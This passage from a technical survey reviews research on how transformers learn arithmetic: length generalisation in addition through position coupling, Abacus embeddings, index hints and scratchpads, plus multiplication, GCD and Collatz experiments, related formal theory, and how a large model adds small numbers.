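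In one typical error, a model trained on 30 digits and tested on 60 wrote the correct markers from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped to 10e27 and continued correctly to 10e0, leaving out ten columns in the middle of the answer. The markers gave the place of every operand digit, but the network still had to write a longer series of markers than it had ever written.

### Matching digits at new distances

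To add a column, a transformer must find the two operand digits that belong to it. Each number in 40241+30320=70561 ends in the same three digits as the corresponding number in 241+320=561, but those digits are in different positions in the string. The table shows the positions of the hundreds digits in both sums, counting characters from the left.

| Hundreds digit of | 241+320=561 | 40241+30320=70561 |
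|---|---|---|
| First operand | 2, at position 1 | 2, at position 3 |
| Second operand | 3, at position 5 | 3, at position 9 |
| Answer | 5, at position 9 | 5, at position 15 |

If every training sum has three-digit operands, a network can get this column right by adding the characters at positions 1 and 5. In the longer sum those positions hold 4 and 1, which come from different columns of the same operand. Positions 13 to 17 never occurred in training.

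Counting distances instead of positions doesn't help. In the short sum, the two operand digits are four and eight places before the answer digit. In the long sum, the digits at those distances are 0 and 3, both from the second operand, so the network would write 3 instead of 5. Matching digits of two n-digit operands are n + 1 places apart, so each new length has a distance that wasn't in the training data.

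Trained networks do line up the wrong digits in longer sums. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found that when networks trained on 10-digit sums got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often added digits next to the correct ones. Writing the matching digits of the two numbers side by side did not fix this, because the networks then put their results in neighbouring places of the answer. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, removed carrying by using a task that only requires lining up two strings of 0s and 1s. Networks with standard position encodings still had trouble with strings longer than those in training.

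Leaving out position encodings isn't a simple fix either. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer without position encodings writes the same first answer digit however the characters before the equals sign are shuffled. They calculated that such a network can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right. Deeper networks can recover some order, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it.

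### Lowest digit first

Writing the answer from the ones digit upwards makes carries easier because the network can work out each carry from the digit it has just written, as the five-parameter adder does.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, compared networks that wrote the lowest digit first with networks that used ordinary order. They tested both on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry, as in 381 + 619 = 1000 for three digits. They trained 20 networks for each maximum length and marked the columns with letters in both versions. Most runs with the lowest digit first were perfect once training went beyond 40 digits, but none in ordinary order generalised. Networks using ordinary order could do these sums after training in which long carries were as common as short ones, so writing the lowest digit first makes the task easier to learn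 but isn't strictly necessary.

The T5 experiments had the opposite result. On 60-digit sums, the 220-million-parameter model's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 0% when it wrote the lowest digit first. The cause remains unclear. Nogueira and colleagues suspected that the model stopped at the highest digit place that appeared in training, but they also found models that ended their answers correctly and dropped digits from the middle.

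### Letters for columns

An index hint is a letter in front of each digit that marks its column, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. Once the network has written b, it can find the earlier b's and read the digits after them, however far away they are. Transformers learn this kind of look-up easily. The series of letters starts at a random point in a longer list, so short training sums between them include all the letters a long sum uses.

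Zhou, Alon and colleagues tried four ways of handling positions and found that none generalised to longer sums without the hints. But the hints double the length of the text, and the network has to write the letters as well as the digits.

### Random position numbers

Another fix deals with positions higher than any seen in training. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) number the tokens with random integers from a much larger range, sorted in increasing order. The five characters of 2+3=5 might receive the numbers 4, 19, 20, 57 and 88. Over many examples, every number in the range appears in training. In tests with 6,000 models on 15 algorithmic tasks, this raised accuracy on longer inputs by 12.0% on average.

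Random position numbers don't indicate which digits have the same place value. Cho and colleagues tested a simpler version that numbers positions consecutively from a random starting point, which also trains every position vector. Their networks still failed on longer sums, so untrained positions are only part of the problem.

The benefit of random positions also depends on how the network uses the position numbers. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that random positions helped an encoding called FIRE but hurt a similar one called KerpleLog. FIRE adjusts each attention score by a learned function of distance, with the distance scaled by how far the text has run.

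### One position number for each column

In May 2024 two groups independently published the most direct repair, which gives all digits in the same column the same position number. McLeish and colleagues call their version Abacus embeddings, and Cho and colleagues call theirs position coupling. For 653 + 49 = 702, Cho and colleagues pad the numbers with zeros and reverse the answer:

| Character | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
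|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The ones digits 3, 9 and 2 all have position number 8, and would still share a position number if each operand had 200 digits. The starting position number, here 6, changes at random during training.

To write the hundreds digit 7, the network needs the 6 and the 0 at position 6, plus the carry, which it can compute from the 5, the 4 and the answer digit 0 at position 7. Cho and colleagues found both steps in the attention patterns of a trained one-layer network, where one head attended to the two digits to add and the other to the three digits that determine the carry.

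They also set weights by hand for a network of this size and proved that it can add numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where d is how many numbers make up each token's vector and the brackets mean rounding down. With d at 64, the limit is over eight million digits. That is a result about what the network can represent. Training reached much shorter sums.

Abacus embeddings use no padding and write all numbers with the lowest digit first, so each column's number is its distance from the start of the operand plus a random offset. With offsets up to 100 and operands up to 20 digits, training covers positions up to about 120, and the network has no trained embeddings beyond that. McLeish and colleagues showed that a smaller range of offsets reduces the length of sums the network can handle. Positions just below the limit can also fail, because they are trained only when a long number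 is given one of the highest offsets.

### Written running totals

A scratchpad is a stretch of text in which the network writes intermediate results before its answer. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, used one to add long lists of numbers. The sum 57 + 48 + 96 becomes

057+048+096=000>750>501>102

where the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 appear with the lowest digit first. Each token has two position numbers, one for its column and one for its place in the list. To write the next total, the network needs only the previous total and one operand.

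Without the running totals, each answer digit depends on a digit from every operand. A network trained without them attended to all of these digits at once, eleven places for eleven operands, and its accuracy outside the trained range was close to zero. Networks that used the scratchpad with FIRE or without any position encoding failed completely on sums of 13 numbers with 13 digits each, so the scratchpad alone wasn't enough.

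Zhou, Bradley and colleagues argue that a scratchpad helps because it turns one prediction that needs many steps into many predictions that need one step each. A badly chosen scratchpad can lower accuracy. This happened when they trained networks to find the most frequent symbol in a list, because the intermediate steps were harder to produce than the answer.

### How reliable the long sums are

The table gives the main results. All scores are exact matches, but the last column matters when comparing them.

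| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Exact match | Runs behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with random positions and FIRE | 1–40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% | best of 10 |
| Abacus | 1–20 digits | up to 100 digits | 92.9% | mean of 3 |
| Abacus in a looped transformer | 1–20 digits | up to 100 digits | 99.1% | mean of 3 |
| Abacus in a looped transformer, offsets up to 101 | 1–20 digits | 120 digits | 95% or more | each of 5 |
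| Position coupling, one layer | 1–30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% | median of 8 |
| Running totals with two position numbers, two layers | up to 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits | at least 90% | median of 6 |

The first row shows the result that Zhou, Alon and colleagues call "not robust". They trained ten networks on the same sums in the same order, varying only the starting weights. All ten added numbers of trained lengths perfectly, so those scores didn't predict which would fail on longer sums. According to McLeish and colleagues' summary, the runs ranged from near-perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. Changing only the order of the training data had a similar effect, and a single network's accuracy on long sums could rise and fall during training. In the runs that hadn't collapsed, over 90% of wrong answers had just one wrong digit.

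Shared column numbers made success far more repeatable. When Cho and colleagues themselves trained networks with index hints on sums of up to 30 digits, the networks reached no further than 50 digits and failed completely from 70. With the same training, position coupling kept median accuracy above 95% at 200 digits. However, Cho and colleagues chose which stage of each training run to test by its error on separate 200-digit sums. Although they didn't use those sums to adjust the weights, this selection is a real advantage if accuracy on long sums fluctuates during training.

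In the last row, the network adds 30 numbers of 30 digits. It has to write 1,023 tokens for each sum, and the score counts the working as well as the answer. If errors were independent, getting 90% of these sums right would require an error rate of about one token in 10,000. Cho and colleagues' standard six-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, with medians as low as 67.8%. They had seen a smaller drop at six layers with two operands, and suspect that larger networks are more likely to find shortcuts that only work at trained lengths.

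Most of these experiments use random operands, so they hardly test long carries. The trained networks' attention patterns suggest that long carries may not be a problem, since a network that reads each carry from the last digit written works the same way however far the carry has come. The 50-digit tests by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues support this for index hints.

### Short programs that work at every length

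Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also proposed a general rule for when transformers extend a task to longer inputs. They wrote tasks as programs in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can easily do. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one transformer layer, and there are no loops or branches. Programs can compare two positions or step to the next one, but they can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving one to find the middle of the text.

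According to their conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- One transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes that solution.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The conjecture fitted their experiments. Networks generalised on counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying lists without repeats, all of which have short programs. They failed on plain addition, on copying lists with repeats, and on parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even).

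Plain addition requires arithmetic on positions to find matching digits, which RASP-L forbids, and its carries start at the lowest digit, which is written last. Index hints let the program find matching digits by searching for a letter instead. Writing the lowest digit first makes each carry available when it is needed, so addition with both changes has a short program. With hints but ordinary digit order, the program is much longer, which is consistent with the extra training data that order required. Fan and colleagues extended RASP-L with a repeated step for their looped transformers.

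"Short" and "easily" are loose terms, and failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. Later work therefore uses C-RASP, a more precisely defined language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count how many earlier symbols meet a condition and compare the totals, so it can check whether a text has more a's than b's. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task with such a program, if training follows an idealised procedure. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this procedure as training a series of transformers on longer and longer inputs until they settle on one algorithm. The proof doesn't cover ordinary gradient descent, but transformers trained that way have largely generalised on tasks with a C-RASP program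 and failed on tasks without one. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) lists the difficulty of addition among the facts that C-RASP explains.

### How long the training examples must be

The C-RASP result guarantees success once the training examples are long enough, but it doesn't specify how long they must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derived the first such lengths in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, for transformers with one or two layers. Their proofs work by showing that short inputs can reproduce the network's behaviour on long ones.

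Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general formula can give the training length needed to guarantee correct answers on longer inputs. They consider an ideal learner that knows the correct rule has a C-RASP program of at most a certain size. It receives the right answer for every input up to length N, and N must be large enough to rule out every wrong program within that size limit. Some sufficient N always exists, because there are only finitely many programs of each size. But once programs have two layers, no algorithm can take the size limit and compute the smallest sufficient N, or even an upper bound on it.

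The proof is by contradiction. If such an overestimate of N could be computed, an algorithm could decide whether two C-RASP programs always agree by running both on every input up to that length. C-RASP programs can express equations such as x × y = z by using the counts of different symbols in a text as the variables. The algorithm could therefore decide whether a set of equations has a solution in whole numbers by checking whether the corresponding program ever accepts an input. Matiyasevich's work showed that no algorithm can do this in general, so the necessary length grows faster than any computable function of program size.

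Real networks store their numbers with a fixed number of digits, which changes the result. For transformers with fixed precision, Yang and colleagues found a bound on example length that grows exponentially with program size, and proved that some tasks do need examples that long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gets much slower, polynomial growth by measuring the inputs in compressed form, where a thousand 9s in a row would count as a short text.

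Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study the tradeoff between the number of training examples and their length. Below a threshold length C, their theorem guarantees nothing. Just above it, the guarantee requires on the order of s^C examples, where s is the number of different symbols, because hardly any random text of that length contains the event that distinguishes the right rule from a wrong one. Somewhat longer texts contain it far more often. In their experiments too, a few long examples could work better than many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

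None of these theorems gives a usable training length for addition, because they cover the hardest task of a given size and addition may be far easier. The bounds of Henry and colleagues also apply to networks without position encodings. For now, experiments are the best guide. With position coupling, one-layer networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits kept their accuracy above 95% up to 70 digits, and those trained on up to 20 digits did so up to 135 digits. Reaching 500 digits required training on up to 160 digits.

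### Networks without position encodings

Nevermann and Gros questioned whether networks need position encodings at all in *Distance generalization in transformers* (September 2026). They trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them on other delays. The text always had the same length, so only the distances were new. Networks without a position encoding handled the new distances best, and those with RoPE did worst. RoPE, which most current language models use, rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position.

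For addition, the evidence favours using a suitable position encoding. Both Cho and colleagues and Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that networks without one did poorly on longer sums. The two findings are compatible because RoPE represents distances, and a network can come to depend on the distances in its training data. Abacus embeddings and position coupling instead make the distance between matching digits irrelevant.

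Nevermann and Gros also tested whether practice at long distances in one task helps with another. They cite earlier work in which networks trained on short examples of one task and long examples of a related one could then handle longer examples of the first. In their own tests, networks learned both to copy all tokens and to copy only the even numbers. RoPE networks mostly got worse at new distances, while networks without a position encoding usually improved at moderately longer distances but got worse at much longer ones.

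### Who lines up the columns

Shared column numbers mark which digits to add together, so one could object that the network hasn't learned addition by itself. McLeish and colleagues point out that people also begin a long sum by lining up the digits in columns. The network still has to learn how to add two digits and how to carry, and to keep doing so for many more columns than it was trained on. Networks with column numbers managed this and networks with ordinary positions didn't, which is strong evidence that alignment was the main obstacle.

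The researchers' code assigned the columns, whereas pupils line up the numbers themselves and can choose another layout for another problem. The same column labels don't suit every task. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. When the numbers grew to as many as 30 digits, Abacus embeddings, which supply the column labels, scored 68.6% and FIRE scored 55.3%. When the list grew to as many as 30 numbers instead, Abacus embeddings scored 9.7% and FIRE scored 21.4%.

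Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when someone already knows which tokens correspond. For numbers in ordinary text, McLeish and colleagues suggest that a simple program could find each number, reverse it and label its digits before the text goes into a language model. They successfully combined Abacus embeddings with FIRE and RoPE on addition, but didn't test the combination on ordinary language.

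## Multiplication: why partial products are hard to learn

A transformer can add 200-digit numbers once someone has lined up the columns, because each column contains only two operand digits. Lining up the columns isn't enough for multiplication, because every digit of one operand has to be multiplied by every digit of the other.

### Sixteen digit pairs and a running carry

Number the digits of the operands a and b from the right, starting at 0. The product of the digits a_i and b_j, a partial product, belongs in column i + j, just as tens times hundreds gives thousands. Each column has a running total,

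t_k = (sum of a_i b_j for all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of t_k goes into the answer, and whatever stands in front of it carries into the next column. For 5176 × 9739 the columns look like this:

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Running total | Digit | Digit pairs involved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6×9 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 7×9, 6×3 | 5 | 86 | 6 | 3 |
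| 2 | 1×9, 7×3, 6×7 | 8 | 80 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 5×9, 1×3, 7×7, 6×9 | 8 | 159 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 5×3, 1×7, 7×9 | 15 | 100 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 5×7, 1×9 | 10 | 54 | 4 | 15 |
| 6 | 5×9 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 16 |
| 7 | none | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

When two four-digit numbers multiply to give 50,409,064, the thousands digit depends directly on four pairs of operand digits, and on six more pairs through the carry. When two numbers are added, the same digit depends on two operand digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Carries in four-digit multiplication can reach 35, as in 9999 × 9999.

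In multiplication, the column rule grows with the length of the numbers. The 200 column cases of addition cover operands of any length, but the middle column of a product of two n-digit numbers requires adding n digit products.

### Taking the written steps away

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written lowest digit first. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the whole answers. Neither training for 60 epochs instead of 13 nor using a network with 12 layers and 8 heads made a difference. A second network of the original size got all 1,000 test products right after training on examples that at first included the intermediate steps, which were then removed a few symbols at a time.

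The method comes from Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. For 12 × 34, the working consists of 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. The network first learns to write this working with the lowest digit first, as 84+063, followed by the answer, 804. Training then removes the working from the left on a fixed schedule, starting with the 8, then the 4, then the plus sign, until only the question and the answer remain. At each stage the network has to do only a little more of the calculation internally.

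Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters. The table gives its exact-match scores.

| Digits per operand | Symbols of working | Never any working | Working kept | Working gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

With eleven digits, the network could no longer do all of the intermediate steps without writing them out. When it wrote out some of them, it got over 70% of products right and was four times as fast as when it wrote out every step.

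The 29% in the first row shows that the 1% accuracy Bai and colleagues reported isn't a fixed limit. Deng and colleagues started from a larger network that had already trained on text, and gave it ten times as many products. They also cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on four-digit products without writing out intermediate steps. More data and more parameters evidently help with four-digit products, but GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell to 1% on five-digit products.

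All these scores are for unseen pairs of the trained length. Removing the written steps may lower accuracy on other kinds of input. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), transformers tracked the state of a simple machine over 25 steps, and their accuracy on inputs drawn in a different way fell as training removed more of the written steps.

### A tree of stored pairs

To find out what the successful network had learned, Bai and colleagues changed one operand digit at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit moved. In the successful network, the scores responded to the operand digits that the answer digit depends on, but in the failed network, the scores for the middle answer digits did not respond to some of them. The researchers could also use a linear formula to estimate the running total t_k much more accurately from the successful network's activations than from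 the failed one's.

The two layers divide the work. In the first layer, a head at a given position attends to one digit of each operand and stores the pair there. In the second layer, the heads that produce an answer digit collect the pairs they need from a few of these positions. For the hundreds digit, the stored pairs are these:

| Position where the first layer stores the pair | Pair | In 5176 × 9739 |
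|---|---|---|
| Ones digit of b | a₂ and b₀ | 1 and 9 |
| Hundreds digit of b | a₁ and b₁, a₀ and b₂ | 7 and 3, 6 and 7 |
| Ones digit of the answer | a₁ and b₀, a₀ and b₁ | 7 and 9, 6 and 3 |

The first three pairs belong to the hundreds column, and the last two supply most of the carry. Bai and colleagues were not certain how the network includes the sixth pair, a₀ and b₀, which has little effect on this digit. They call the pattern an attention tree because, in a diagram, the answer digit branches into stored pairs and each pair branches into two operand digits.

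An attention head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors. Each pair of digits therefore maps to its own point, which later weights can use to compute the product. The digit vectors form two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. This shape is related to the circle in the modular-addition networks and is built from waves that repeat every 10, 5 and 2 digits.

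### Predicting the running total

The failed network learned the two lowest answer digits and the highest one almost at once. It learned the hundreds digit later, and never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest. The highest digit is easier to learn than its place at the end of the carry chain suggests, because the rough size of the operands mostly determines it.

Bai and colleagues then tried to repair ordinary training without any written steps. They attached a linear read-out to two heads in the second layer and added a second error to the usual one:

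total error = error on the answer digits + λ × error on the running totals

where λ sets the weight of the extra task. For 5176 × 9739, the read-outs had to produce 54, 86, 80, 159 and so on. With this addition, the two-layer network learned all the digits and reached 99% accuracy. Its attention formed a similar tree, although one head also gathered all the necessary digits at once.

A two-layer network can represent four-digit multiplication, and it learned to multiply from the same products once it was also trained to predict the running totals. This is strong evidence that ordinary training failed because gradient descent does not find the solution from the answers alone. The fix is of little use for other problems, because someone has to know in advance which intermediate quantity the network should predict.

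### A space between the digits

A much smaller change, putting a space between neighbouring digits, can also work. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million products of numbers up to 9999, with no intermediate steps and the highest digit first. Without the spaces, exact match was 1%. With them, it was 89%, 80% and 78% across three random starts.

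The networks learned the outermost digits of the answer first and the middle digits last. This order matches the number of digit pairs that contribute to each column, which is largest in the middle. Most of the remaining errors were in the two middle digits, and these errors were nearly always exactly 1, as they would be if the carry were one too high or too low.

The network seems to compute the carry at the spaces. Just before each digit, the activations at the space lie on a ring, and their position on the ring corresponds to the size of the carry. Satariyan and colleagues copied the activations at one of these spaces from one product into another. They chose products with carries of 5 and 10 whose columns nearly always had the same sum of partial products. In up to 84% of cases, the answer digit changed to the one implied by the copied carry. Because the column sums matched, the copied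 activations might contain the whole running total instead of the carry alone.

It is still not known why the spaces help. One possible reason is that a space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent the current one. But spaces also give the network more positions at which to compute, and they may make the columns easier to line up. The comparison is also uneven, because Satariyan and colleagues trained the version without spaces only once.

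### The same product on a grid

Bai and colleagues blame long-range dependency, meaning that an answer digit depends on many digits far away in the text. Wei (2026) rejects this diagnosis in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the distance comes from writing the operands in a line and answering in a fixed number of layers, and that it disappears if the digits are arranged differently.

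Wei's arrangement is a grid for binary numbers. The cell in row i and column j holds a_i × b_j, which is 1 if both bits are 1. Its place value depends on i + j, so moving a value one row down and one column left doesn't change its worth. At every step, all values move this way towards the first column. There, any two 1s in a cell carry as a single 1 to the row below. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the grid changes as follows, with the lowest place first.

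| Step | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The last row reads 1001, or 9. No cell ever needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours.

A network with 321 parameters learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. It takes a 3 × 3 block of cells as input and predicts the change in the middle one. After every step the program rounds all cells to whole numbers, so small errors can't build up. The network then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits (2,467 decimal digits) without an error, though Wei tested only 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. Long carries are unlikely to cause errors that these tests missed, because a cell in the first column never exceeds 3. It receives at most a remainder of 1, a carry of 1 and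 an incoming 1. So only a limited number of local patterns can occur, and short numbers already produce the ones that matter.

The designer gave the network a lot of help. The grid it received already contained every partial product, so it only had to add them. In training, it was shown the correct next grid for single steps from the middle of a calculation, much as a hand-written expert had taught an earlier network to multiply 600-digit binary numbers. It also received each cell's parity as an extra input. The Neural GPU had already used the idea of repeating one local rule in 2015, with far less help, to generalise from 20-bit to 2,000-bit multiplication.

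The layout alone doesn't solve the problem either. Wei gave the same grid to five other designs, including three transformers, and all failed on larger grids when they had to repeat their step. Wei reports that all five had learned single steps perfectly. That can't be true of the simplest one, which computes each cell's new value from that cell alone and so can't move anything between cells.

The two accounts conflict less than Wei's title suggests. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit of the product depends on ten digit pairs in any layout. On the grid, that information travels in many short steps, which Wei doesn't count as a long-range dependency. Bai and colleagues' network has to collect all of it in two layers. Wei agrees with Bai and colleagues that a transformer trained on plain strings of digits gets stuck. Their remedies also fit Wei's argument quite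 well, since written steps turn one distant dependency into several nearer ones. Wei's stronger claim, that multiplication was never hard, holds only for someone who already knows the long-multiplication algorithm and can build the layout around it.

### Arithmetic load

The number of digit pairs also predicts language models' accuracy on multiplication fairly well. In an influential early measurement, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 59% on products of two three-digit numbers. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, covering nearly every pair up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on held-out products of the trained sizes but failed on larger ones, even when its training included written steps.

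Dziri and colleagues describe a calculation as a graph in which each intermediate result depends on earlier ones. Models got most single steps right, but errors spread from one step to the next. Suppose each step failed independently 1% of the time. The 16 digit products needed to multiply two four-digit numbers would then all be right 85% of the time, but the 100 needed for two ten-digit numbers only 37% of the time. But the answer didn't always depend on the written steps. On four-digit by two-digit products, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained a mistake. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers were memorised.

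Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested newer models on 10,000 products, giving each one as text, as an image and, where the model allowed it, as speech. They measure difficulty by "arithmetic load":

C = (digits in both operands) × (non-zero digits in both operands)

For 47 × 36 this gives 4 × 4 = 16. If both operands have n digits and no zeros, C is 4n², or four times the number of digit pairs. The table shows the load at which each model's fitted accuracy curve falls to 50%.

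| Model | Numerals as text | Image of numerals | Image of number words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 52 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 67 | 61 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 62 | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 75 | 74 |

A load of 50 corresponds to operands of about three and a half digits, and 75 to a little over four. The load is a rough measure because it ignores carries, but in most cases it accounted for over half of the variation in accuracy. Giving the problems as speech made almost no difference in the two model families that accept speech input. When the models only had to report the numbers, their accuracy was above 99% in every format, so the failures came mainly from the calculation.

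Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't fit the pattern. It made no errors up to a load of 100, the top of the original range, and began making them only around 360, with operands of nine or ten digits. It took over an hour per format, while the other models took minutes, and produced at least ten times as much text. Balter and colleagues don't analyse that text, but the result is consistent with the effect of written working on GPT-2 Small. The thresholds in the table therefore describe particular models at a particular level of effort, not a limit on language models in general.

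### Greatest common divisors and the number base

The base in which a network's input numbers are written can determine which rules it learns. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two operands up to a million, such as 40 for 160 and 120, with the operands given as digits in various bases. Charton measured the networks' accuracy on random pairs and counted how many of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100 they got right.

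| Base | Accuracy on random pairs | Correct divisors, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 997 | 61.3% | 1 |
| 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

The first row shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of whether a network has learned to calculate. About 61% of random integer pairs have no common divisor except 1, so a network that always answers 1 scores about 61%.

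The best bases for finding greatest common divisors are divisible by many small primes, because the last digits of a number then show many of its divisors. In base 10, a number ending in 0 or 5 is a multiple of 5, but the last digit doesn't show whether a number is a multiple of 3. A base-10 network therefore answered 5 for pairs whose greatest common divisor is 15, and 1 for pairs where it is 3 or 7. For almost every pair, it gave the largest common divisor it could detect. Model size hardly mattered, and in base 30 a network with under 300,000 parameters and one with 714 million both got about 93%.

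Networks could eventually learn other primes. In base 1,000, one network learned nothing new for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each, then learned to detect multiples of 3 within a few epochs. The choice of training examples made a bigger difference. When small operands were as common as large ones, the base-10 network got 48 divisors right instead of 13. Making large divisors more common as well brought the best networks to 91.

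When Charton made all divisors equally frequent, the answers became erratic. A base-10 network treated pairs with the greatest common divisor 1, 3, 7 or 9 as one class, and its answer for the whole class switched from 1 to 19, then 73, then 7 within a few epochs. The network had learned to sort pairs by the divisors it could detect. It normally answered with the most common divisor in each class, but when all were equally frequent, its choice was arbitrary.

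### Loops in the Collatz sequence

In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) found a different set of rules in a harder task. The task is to take an odd number n, replace it with (3n + 1)/2 repeatedly until the result is even, then halve that until it is odd again. Starting from 13, this gives 20, then 10, then the answer, 5. The number of repetitions in each of these two loops depends on how n ends in binary.

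They trained one network for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to 10^12. Bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7% accuracy. Nearly all even bases got at least 88%, while most odd bases stayed below 80%, with base 11 at 37% and base 3 at 25%. Hardly any test number had appeared in training, so the networks with high scores did generalise, though only within the trained range.

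Accuracy rose in sudden jumps to the same levels in every base. At each jump a network learned all numbers with a particular binary ending, and until then it got almost none of them right.

| Level | New binary endings | Bases that stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 001 | 3 |
| 37.5% | 1011 | 11 |
| 56% | 1101 and 00111 | 5, 13, 19 and others |
| 72% | 00101, 10011 and 101111 | 7, 21, 27 and others |

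Each ending corresponds to one combination of loop lengths. When a network failed, it usually did the right arithmetic but repeated it too few times. For example, the base-11 network hadn't learned the binary ending 1101. For numbers with that ending, such as 13, it stopped halving after one step, which turns 13 into 10 instead of 5. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the arithmetic was easy to learn and that the difficulty was in determining how many times to repeat it.

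Even bases help because a number's last digits in an even base determine its last bits in binary. In base 24, which is 8 × 3, the last digit determines the last three bits. In an odd base, telling whether a number is odd or even requires every digit, so it is surprising that odd-base networks sorted numbers by their last bits at all. They don't seem to convert the number to binary first, because networks trained only to convert between bases nearly always failed. Only 8 of 108 scored 98% or more, and in those 8, either one base was a power of two times the other or both were powers of two.

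The remedy that worked for common divisors failed here. Making long first loops more common in training reduced the accuracy of odd-base networks to almost 0%. On the seemingly easier task of predicting only the two loop lengths, the odd-base networks stayed at 25% because they always answered 1 and 1. Charton and Narayanan suspect that gradient descent gets stuck on this answer because at least one of its two numbers is right three times out of four.

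## How large language models add small numbers

Large language models learn arithmetic mostly from ordinary text, without the special layouts and position codes that helped the small networks. Most can still answer 36 + 59 without writing out any steps, and many write 95 as a single token, so the whole calculation must happen in one pass through the layers. A correct answer doesn't show which method the model used, because a model with billions of parameters could store all 10,000 two-digit sums. Researchers have therefore examined the activations inside several models and altered them to see how the answers change.

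### A rough size and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two paths that run side by side:

- The rough path combines "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" and produces "the sum is near 92".
- The exact path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and produces "the sum ends in 5".

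The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method doesn't need to carry a 1, because the size estimate includes the effect of the carry. The estimate can be rough, since any value between 90 and 100 leads to 95.

The exact path needs a table with only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits. The entry for 6 and 9 works for 36 + 59, 16 + 79 and 98 other two-digit sums, while a table of whole sums would need a separate entry for each.

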